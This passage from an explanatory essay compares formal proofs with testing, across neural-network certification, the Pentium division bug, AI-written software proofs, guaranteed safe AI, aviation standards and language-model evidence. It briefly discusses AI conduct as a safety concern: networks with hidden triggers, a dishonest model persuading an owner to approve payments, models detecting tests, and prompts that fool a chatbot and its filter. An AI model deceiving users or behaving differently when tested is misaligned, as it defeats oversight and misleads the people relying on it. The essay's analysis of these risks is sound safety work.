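Certified training has the opposite effect. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a network's errors on example inputs. Certified training also calculates a bound on the worst error within a small box around each example, often with intervals, and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. In the two-neuron network, the interval bound was 2 although the true maximum was 1. Certified training would tend to move the weights away from such values, towards a network for which bounds that take little compute are nearly exact.

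Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, each checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 questions. These are the figures for CIFAR-10:

| Network and size of change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
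| Standard, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard network but has fewer proofs. If every unfinished question had ended in a proof, the wide network would have reached 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but a buyer who needs proofs would have to choose the standard one.

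At 8/255, the network mislabels more than four in ten unaltered images. Dolcetti and colleagues cite this loss of accuracy as a reason few developers use certified training.

A buyer can protect against hidden triggers by rejecting any network that a sound verifier fails to prove safe. The buyer then doesn't need to find the trigger or trust the trainer, because a network is rejected even if its trigger is hidden so well that the verifier reaches no conclusion. Certified training makes this policy more practical because more networks without triggers pass. But the proof has to cover inputs that contain the trigger. A proof for changes of 2 brightness levels around a photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover a bright yellow sticker on the sign.

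## What a proof covers and what it leaves out

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. The verifier checks whether the modeled system has the property in the modeled environment. It doesn't check whether the inputs are right, so a correct proof can mislead if the real system or environment differs from its model, or if the property isn't what people wanted.

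### System, environment and property

Suppose a car's software brakes for obstacles at the last safe moment. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the car stops within a distance of

vt + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 43.3 metres to stop, given a half-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. If the software always brakes when a stationary obstacle is that far away, basic physics proves that the car never hits one.

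On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, and it would then hit the obstacle at 14 metres per second, or about 51 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its model of the environment included only dry roads. Its model of the system could also be wrong, because it assumes that the camera reports every obstacle, and a real detector might miss grey objects on gravel. The proven property also doesn't require the car to be useful, since a car that never moves satisfies it.

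If an engineer tried to be safe by letting the other vehicles in the model do anything at all, the verifier would produce endless counterexamples of no practical interest, because another driver can always ram the car. Seshia and colleagues expect this to make verification useless in heavy traffic. They suggest working out the weakest assumptions under which the proof still holds and having the car check them while it drives.

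A mathematical model of software can differ from the real program. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the rules that stop users of a payment network from spending money they need for fees. The engineers started from a design document, before anyone had written the program, and found a flaw in the design within a few weeks. Their proof covered a model of the rules, so they later had to prove separately that the C++ function in the real program behaved like the model.

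The software underneath a verified program can also contain errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The attacker fuzzed the library, running it on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs, and found a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The overflow was in the runtime of Lean, the language this version of zlib is written in. Every Lean program depends on the runtime, and the proof about zlib assumed the runtime was correct.

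### Properties that people can and can't write down

Engineers can state some properties exactly. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes outside its own memory. An access limit might require the right key to open a file, and a speed limit might prohibit a robot arm from moving faster than 25 centimetres per second. A computer can check an address, a key or a speed, so there is no doubt about whether a given run breaks the rule.

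"The assistant never deceives its user" is much harder to specify formally. Whether an answer deceives someone depends on what that person already believes and will conclude from it, and neither appears in the text. Requiring every statement to be true would not prevent deception. Suppose an investment fund gains 10%, 12% and 9% in three years and loses 40% in the fourth. The assistant could truthfully say that the fund rose in three of the last four years, but £100 invested at the start would now be worth about £81. A rule that the assistant must mention losses would deal with this example, but not with the many other ways to mislead people with true statements.

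Even the specification of a simple property can be incomplete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but similar ones are harder to spot in a specification hundreds of pages long.

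Seshia and colleagues think that specifying a learned component may be impossible for some tasks, and is often unnecessary. They recommend specifying the whole system instead. For example, engineers can require a vehicle to keep its distance from every object without specifying how its neural network should recognise a pedestrian. Similarly, if a chatbot can spend its owner's money, an engineer can try to prove that the payment software rejects any transfer above £100 without the owner's approval. The proof would hold whatever text the chatbot produced, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest chatbot from persuading the owner to approve a transfer.

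### The Pentium division bug

Arithmetic is one of the easiest things to specify, and the Pentium's faulty division table is the best-known arithmetic error that a proof would have caught. Intel eventually agreed to replace the chips (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

The chip used a form of long division in base 4. Gwennap explains in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that at each step the chip used the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor to look up the next digit in a table with 2,048 cells. The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a later negative digit could make up for one that was slightly too large.

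Later digits can make up for only so much. Together they can contribute at most

2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

of the divisor, so each step must leave a remainder no larger than two thirds of the divisor in either direction. Five cells that should have held 2 gave 0 instead. The digit 2 is correct only when the remainder before subtraction is at least 4/3 of the divisor. With the digit 0 the chip subtracted nothing, which left at least twice as much as the later digits could make up for, and the answer came out wrong.

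To prove the divider correct, an engineer would have to check the two-thirds rule for every cell that a division can reach. There are at most 2,048 such cells, whereas no tester could try every pair of 64-bit numbers. The five faulty cells would fail the check whatever caused the fault. Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving out their entries, but *Intel's $475 million error* disputes that explanation.

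Random tests rarely reach these cells. The divisor must start with one of five bit patterns, and Edelman (1997) proves that six 1s in a row must follow. Only about one divisor in 200 meets both conditions, and even then most dividends give the right answer. Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion goes wrong. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

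A 100 MHz Pentium could do at most 220 billion divisions a day, so a finished chip could do 27 billion in about three hours, plus the time to check the answers. Before manufacture, engineers have only a simulation of the chip. The last column of the table is based on an assumed simulation speed of 100 clock cycles per second, a million times slower than the chip.

| Kind of test | Divisions for a 95% chance of an error | Time on a finished chip | Time in the simulation |
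|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 27 billion | 3 hours | 340 years |
| Divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 600,000 | a quarter of a second | 3 days |

The second row uses an estimate by the chip designer Tim Coe that divisions of this kind fail about once in 200,000 times. Coe knew where to look because the error was already known. A simulation of the divider alone would also run faster, and many computers could share the work. But the engineers also had to test the rest of the processor, and the three-hour test became possible only after the chip was made, with the error already in it. Intel found the error through its own testing in June 1994. By December it had shipped an estimated 4 to 5 million faulty chips.

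Intel and IBM then disagreed about how much the error mattered. Intel assumed that a spreadsheet user does 1,000 divisions a day on random numbers, and calculated one wrong answer every 27,000 years. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day and an error rate of one in 100 million, because everyday calculations such as 4.1 − 1.1 tend to produce the dangerous divisors. It calculated one wrong answer every 24 days and stopped selling Pentium computers. Gwennap considers IBM's figure far too high, since recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions. Edelman doubts that anyone can work out the true risk. Both companies were guessing which divisions users would do and how often, and those guesses wouldn't have mattered if Intel had proved the divider correct for every input.

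### Proof in place of testing at Intel

Intel later made formal verification a routine part of designing arithmetic circuits. In 2009 Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that they had used proof as the main way to check the Core i7's execution cluster, which carries out the processor's basic operations, and had dropped coverage-driven testing there. The work took about 20 person-years.

They used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on symbols instead of 0s and 1s. With the inputs a, b and c, the small circuit from the section on chip testing gives the formula (a AND b) OR c. A program then compares this formula with the specification. A single run covers all eight input combinations, so it would expose the XOR gate that passes all four stuck-at tests. For a large multiplier, the formulas become too big to handle, so engineers have to split the problem into smaller proofs.

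A proof about one part of a chip relies on assumptions about the signals that the other parts send it. If an assumption is wrong, the finished chip can contain an error that the proof appears to rule out. The proof also covers only the design, so the factory still has to test every chip for stuck wires and other defects.

lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes a more recent project, which verified an open-source processor core against the official specification of its instructions. It reports that the core performs the same memory operations as the specification for any stream of instructions, however long. Hardware proofs more commonly cover only a limited number of steps, so they can miss an error that appears later, just as a finite test set can miss one in a state machine. lowRISC still recommends using ordinary tests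 alongside the proof.

### Proofs written by AI

Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, also took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 to one. Very few software projects can commit that much labor.

The human work needed to write proofs has fallen quickly since 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's programming tool could complete many complex proof steps, though it still needed an expert to manage it. In February 2026 Theorem, a company that develops AI for verifying programs, announced that AI had translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

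In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem moved from proving textbook statements to proving properties of software in everyday use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes an input to the library. Claude turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that, on every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs.

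The theorems cover 239 entry points. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. A library could still crash if another program used it in a way that no entry point does. It could also give wrong answers. An image decoder that turned every photograph black without crashing would satisfy its theorem. The seL4 proof is stronger in this respect because it shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. The costs of the two projects therefore aren't directly comparable.

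The theorems describe compiled code, so the verifier can find errors that the compiler introduced. A proof about source code doesn't cover these errors, because it relies on the compiler to translate the code correctly. Leip (2026) makes this argument in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* for a proof about a program compiled for x86, a much more widely used type of processor than RISC-V.

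Trying to prove these theorems also exposed errors that years of fuzzing had missed. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired the errors it found and proved the theorems for the repaired programs, so those proofs don't cover the old versions. It failed to prove the theorem for some of the targets it tried.

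Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small core program in the proof language Rocq checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof they write. Checkers can have errors too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had some, and that several versions of its checker exist in different programming languages, so one can catch another's mistakes.

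The theorems are about ordinary code, and they would be just as true if a dishonest model had written the proofs. They therefore don't certify Claude or show how it will respond to its next request.

People still have to decide what to prove, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say this is now the bottleneck. In an Anthropic experiment that supports this view, researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have followed (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). When the model tried to prove the code correct informally, without a proof checker, it found eight of the bugs if it had to infer the rule from the code and all 21 if the researchers told it the rule. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data, but that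 would have helped it in both conditions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues, Seshia among them, proposed applying this approach to AI systems that act in the world. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

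These correspond closely to the environment, the property and the procedure that Seshia had described earlier. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a proof that the risk of some harm stays below a stated limit.

The main difficulty is the world model. Dickson, a critic of the proposal, points out that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology or society. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that it was free of certain internal errors, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

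Dickson also considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. The proof would need a model of how a new virus affects a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The model would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. Researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about a billion terabytes.

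Tegmark and Omohundro, who had published a similar proposal in 2023, had a narrower aim for DNA. They wanted synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine only has to compare each order with a list, so nobody has to simulate a body. The guarantee is also weaker because it doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list, just as a fault model in chip testing doesn't cover faults it leaves out.

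Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to verify whatever systems already exist. Omohundro also argued that physicists already know all the laws that govern everyday events. That is probably true, but nobody can calculate the behaviour of a city or a virus from those laws. Engineers instead use simplified models based on measurements, and any error in those models can make a proof's conclusion wrong about the real system.

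Omohundro's more modest aim is to protect infrastructure. An untrusted AI would design software or hardware and supply a proof that the design is safe, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. The 2026 library proofs worked much like this. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a doctorate by 2026. AI has gone well beyond that, proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026.

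Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but expected it to help much less with modelling the world and writing specifications. The successes so far don't settle this disagreement, since they come from mathematics and software, where people can define the objects exactly. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that even for software, someone must first write the specification, and verified programs may still behave unexpectedly once people use them.

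ARIA, a British government research agency, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. The programme set out to develop tools for all three parts of the proposal and to try them on practical problems such as running electricity grids. A grid is a more promising subject than a human body because engineers already have good equations for it and can state its safety limits as numbers.

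Dickson's last objection is that users can't tell whether a proof describes the system they are using, whether that is a machine in front of them or a chatbot they reach over the internet. Cryptography now offers a partial answer for chatbots. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The researchers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 words or word fragments takes about 17 seconds, but producing such proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally.

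A customer could ask for proofs of a random sample of replies. If the provider couldn't predict which ones, 299 valid proofs would give 95% confidence that the agreed model wrote more than 99% of the replies. Anthropic warns, however, that the published method, the formal proofs about it and the running code may not match exactly. A valid proof shows only which model wrote a reply, so the reply may still be wrong or misleading.

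## How engineers and regulators combine tests and proofs

An engineer can prove from physics and the controller's program that the car in the previous section stops in time if its detector reports the obstacle and its brakes work as assumed. But only tests can show how often a learned detector reports obstacles. Anyone who vouches for the whole car needs both results and has to work out what they guarantee together.

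### A tested detector and a proved brake

Engineers have proved that the car's controller stops it short of any stationary obstacle that the detector reports at least 43.3 metres away. The proof assumes that the car never exceeds 20 metres per second, and that the brakes act within half a second and slow the car by at least 6 metres per second squared.

A tester tries the detector, a neural network, on 30,000 independent encounters with obstacles, drawn in the proportions found on the road. An encounter counts as a miss if the network hasn't reported the obstacle by the time it is 43.3 metres away. The network misses none, so by the rule of three the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000.

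The car can hit an obstacle only if the detector misses it, an assumption of the proof is false, or the controller brakes too late although neither of these has happened. The proof rules out the last case, so for each encounter

chance of a collision ≤ chance of a miss + chance that an assumption is false.

If the assumptions always hold, the chance of a collision is below 1 in 10,000, with the same 95% confidence. A fleet that meets a million obstacles a year could hit up to 100 of them. If one encounter in 1,000 happens on a road so wet that the car brakes at only half the assumed deceleration, the bound rises to 11 in 10,000. Testing the detector on ten times as many obstacles would lower it only to 10.1 in 10,000.

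Driving the complete car at 30,000 obstacles without a collision would establish the same bound of 1 in 10,000 without a proof. But the proof lets the tester use recorded approaches instead of driving at obstacles. Engineers can also replace the controller and prove the new one correct without repeating the detector tests. The proof also covers combinations of speed and distance that rarely occur in trials.

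The trials have to be independent. Fifty minutes of video at ten frames a second contains 30,000 frames, but these are not 30,000 independent trials, because neighbouring frames show the same obstacle in the same light. The tester also needs trials on empty roads, because a detector that reports an obstacle in every frame would pass all 30,000 obstacle trials but prevent the car from moving.

### Why a second detector may add little

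Suppose engineers add a second detector, so that the car brakes if either one reports an obstacle. It also passes 30,000 trials. Multiplying the two bounds suggests that both miss the same obstacle less than once in 100 million encounters, but the correct formula is

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses when A has missed.

The trials bound B's miss rate over all encounters, but the formula requires its miss rate on the obstacles that A has missed, which may be much harder to detect than average. Suppose one obstacle in 20,000 is a grey object on gravel, and both networks miss all of these and nothing else. Each network is within its bound of 1 in 10,000, but the pair misses 1 in 20,000, which is 5,000 times the claimed rate. There is a 22% chance that a set of 30,000 trials contains no such object, so both networks could pass. The freight-train detector described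 earlier depends on the same independence assumption for six channels.

The two test results alone show only that the pair misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000, which was already known for one detector. Testing the pair directly for 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million encounters without a miss. Testing B only on the obstacles A misses would take just as many. The tester would need 30,000 of A's misses to show that B misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them, and if A misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, collecting those misses takes 300 million encounters.

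A smaller study can support a weaker claim. If A misses 1 in 20,000, the tester can collect 100 of its misses in about 2 million encounters. If B catches all 100, it probably misses fewer than 3% of the obstacles that A misses, so the pair misses at most about 1.5 in a million. Replacing one camera with a radar should help, since colour doesn't affect radar, but the tester still has to measure how much it helps.

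### Verified limits on a learned component

Engineers can also put a small verified program between a learned component and the machine it controls. Suppose another network decides when the car accelerates, and nobody has proved anything about it. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the car also has a simple verified controller and a verified switch. The switch lets the network drive only while the simple controller could still take over and stop the car in time.

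The switch has to allow for what the car could do before the next check. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could cover 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes 27.2 metres. So the network may keep control only if the obstacle is at least 28.7 metres away, and otherwise the simple controller brakes.

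The proof works by induction. The car starts far enough from the obstacle, and after each step it is either still far enough away or already braking in time. It therefore never hits a reported obstacle, whatever the network does. The network's weights don't appear in the proof, so the result also holds for a retrained network or one with a hidden trigger.

A safety shield intervenes less because it computes which actions are safe at each step and replaces only the unsafe ones. If the obstacle is 28 metres away, the shield blocks acceleration but lets the network hold its speed, which requires only 27.8 metres.

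A runtime monitor checks whether an assumption still holds while the system is in use. It might compare the car's actual deceleration with the assumed 6 metres per second squared. If it measures only 3, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 76.7 metres instead of 43.3. To stop within 43.3 metres, the car then has to stay below about 14.7 metres per second (53 km/h). But the monitor can't measure the deceleration until the car brakes, which may be too late for the first obstacle on a wet road.

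It is harder to monitor whether a camera image is unlike anything in the training data. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that networks often give confident answers on unfamiliar images, and that guarantees against this require strong assumptions about the data. Such a monitor is usually learned too, and has its own miss rate. The switch and the shield also depend on the detector, since neither can react to an undetected obstacle.

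### Tests that support a proof, and proofs that save tests

Engineers can test a proof's assumptions separately. To check the brakes, they only need to measure stops on an empty road. If 299 stops on a representative sample of roads all reach the assumed deceleration, they can be 95% confident that at least 99% of stops do. But the remaining 1% could add one collision in 100 encounters, far more than the detector does. Engineers can instead measure 30,000 stops, or prove the controller safe for a lower deceleration, which requires the detector to work at a greater distance.

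A proof can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose a verifier has proved a property for most of a network's possible inputs, and the unproved region contains a share w of the inputs in real use. If n random tests from that region are all clean, the failure rate in use is, with 95% confidence, below about

w × 3/n.

For w = 1%, 300 tests instead of 30,000 are enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. The tester has to estimate w from recorded inputs, which is easy because nobody has to judge the outputs.

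This works well for networks like those in ACAS Xu, whose five inputs a verifier can divide into boxes. It hardly helps with a network that processes camera images. Almost no future image will fall inside the small sets that robustness proofs cover, so w stays close to 100%.

### Safety cases

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) treats both testing and formal verification as sources of evidence for such a case. If a model fails either, the developers go back to the data or the training. Houben and colleagues expect the argument for a complex system to need many safety mechanisms, because most mechanisms address only one weakness.

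A safety case for the car might claim that, on dry roads, it hits fewer than 1 in 10,000 stationary obstacles. The claim depends on at least five others:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports obstacles in time | 30,000 clean trials | The trials don't resemble real roads |
| The controller stops the car after a report | Proof | The specification leaves out a case, such as a steep hill |
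| The brakes are as strong and fast as assumed | Measured stops, runtime monitor | The brakes wear out |
| The program in the car matches the one in the proof | Analysis of the compiled code, tests on the real hardware | The compiler or the processor has a fault |
| Nothing has changed since the tests | Version records | An update changes the detector |

Setting out the argument like this helps a reviewer find its weakest step, which here may well be the brakes. It also shows how uncertainty adds up. If each of the five claims has 95% confidence, the confidence that all of them hold could be as low as 75%. But a safety case can omit a danger nobody thought of, just as a fault model can omit a fault.

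### Proofs in place of tests for aircraft software

Aviation has detailed rules on when a proof may replace a test. Its main software standard, DO-178C, and the supplement on formal methods, DO-333, both date from 2011. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that developers must show that a program meets its requirements for normal inputs and copes with abnormal ones. Under DO-333, they may use proof for either. Before DO-333, a company that wanted to use proof had to persuade the authorities to accept it as an alternative method. NASA notes that this is no longer necessary.

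A developer who relies on tests also has to measure structural coverage, for example by checking that the tests run every statement. The measurement can reveal missing tests, missing requirements, or code that nobody asked for. It doesn't apply to a proof, which already considers every run of the program, so DO-333 replaces it with four other checks:

- The developer proves every requirement in full, and knows and justifies every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can produce.
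- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- The outputs depend only on the data that the design intended.
- Reviewers look for code that no requirement calls for, using methods other than formal ones.

Formal proofs can catch some errors that tests tend to miss. If a login program must accept only the stored password, a version that also accepts a secret password can't be proved to meet that requirement. But Moy and Ledinot warn that formal methods can't find every missing requirement.

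Airbus used proof in place of unit tests, which check individual functions, for parts of the critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. Engineers write a formula for what each function must do, and a program tries to prove that the C code satisfies it. The engineers still have to show that the compiler preserved the proved properties. They also test how the parts work together, including timing and hardware. Even so, the total effort was lower than with unit tests, mainly because engineers can easily repeat the proofs after a change.

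Engineers at Dassault-Aviation tried formal proof on flight control software for business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. They wanted to show that unusual inputs could not violate a few hundred assertions in the code. A tool that propagates intervals through the program, much like interval bound propagation in a neural network, proved about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers handled the rest. Dassault couldn't say whether proof was cheaper than testing, because its engineers had previously done this check by hand.

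Developers can also prove properties of the compiled program directly, as Airbus did for worst-case running time. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that this adds one objective, for checking the verification itself.

### Rules for learned components

These rules fit neural networks badly because nobody writes a network's weights to meet individual requirements. Structural coverage doesn't help either, because a single test can give a neural network 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

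EASA, the European aviation regulator, published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It expects developers to measure a trained model's performance on an independent test set and to test each requirement individually. They should also test the model in bad weather, on unfamiliar inputs and against deliberate attacks. EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness, but notes that they currently appear limited to local evaluations. It suggests using them to find inputs the model gets wrong, so that developers can add those inputs to the training data. Proofs can therefore add to the evidence for robustness, but they don't replace measuring overall performance.

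EASA also asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a model may do in use than on its training data. One formula in the guidance says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√{[d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N},

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different functions the model family can represent. For d = 1 million and N = 10 million, the bound is 55 percentage points, which is useless. Bringing it down to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests using a large test set instead. About 15,000 independent test images are enough to estimate a fixed model's error rate to within one point at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model.

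EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with the avionics company Collins Aerospace, tried formal methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The estimate is used only for maintenance on the ground. The methods helped check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but the study concluded that the tools need further work before they can handle networks with many inputs.

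Aviation components are graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it wouldn't affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D, and the pilot makes the decision. The evidence consisted of the network's design, its training data and process, and test results.

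ARP6983, also called ED-324, is the proposed international standard for learned components. Its first edition will cover only models that stop learning before use, up to level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard takes a performance-based approach, in which safety means meeting performance thresholds with an acceptable error. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished model.

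Outside aviation, the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust.

| Document | Status | May a proof replace tests? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Published in 2011 | Yes, for showing that code meets its requirements on normal and abnormal inputs |
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | Published in 2024 | Not for overall performance; it can support claims of robustness |
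| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | It describes how to prove robustness, and regulators decide what such a proof is worth |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Nobody can rely on it yet |

EASA is also preparing binding rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act, and in June 2026 it proposed a third issue of its guidance (EASA, 2026). It also suggests that an AI tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026).

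### Evidence for language models

Almost all the evidence that developers publish about frontier language models is behavioural. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports automated tests of the model's behaviour and an examination of its internal activity. That examination can give a reason to distrust a test result, but it doesn't prove a property for every input in a stated set or bound a failure rate.

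Aviation authorities would struggle even to start assessing a general chatbot. EASA suggests that they first ask what task a system has, what the limits of its operating conditions are and what nobody should use it for. A general chatbot has no single task, and its users can type anything. DO-333 also requires developers to justify every assumption behind a proof. Safety testing of a language model relies on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which is hard to justify if it can detect a test.

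Developers can still combine tests and proofs when a model acts through other software. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 payments a day through a formally verified payment program that rejects any payment above £100. If tests show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments are wrong, the average loss is at most £10 a day. But an attacker who finds a prompt that makes every payment go wrong could steal £100,000 a day. If the program also caps total payments to unapproved recipients at £500 a day, the attacker can't send them more than that, whatever the model does.

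Developers can't set a comparable limit on what a chatbot writes, because a program can add up pounds but can't calculate how much a paragraph would help someone make a weapon. They can filter the answers with a second model, but it will also miss some harmful ones. A request worded to fool the chatbot may also produce an answer that fools the filter, so the filter may miss a larger share of the chatbot's harmful answers than it missed in tests. Multiplying the filter's miss rate in tests by the chatbot's rate of harmful answers could therefore underestimate how many get through.
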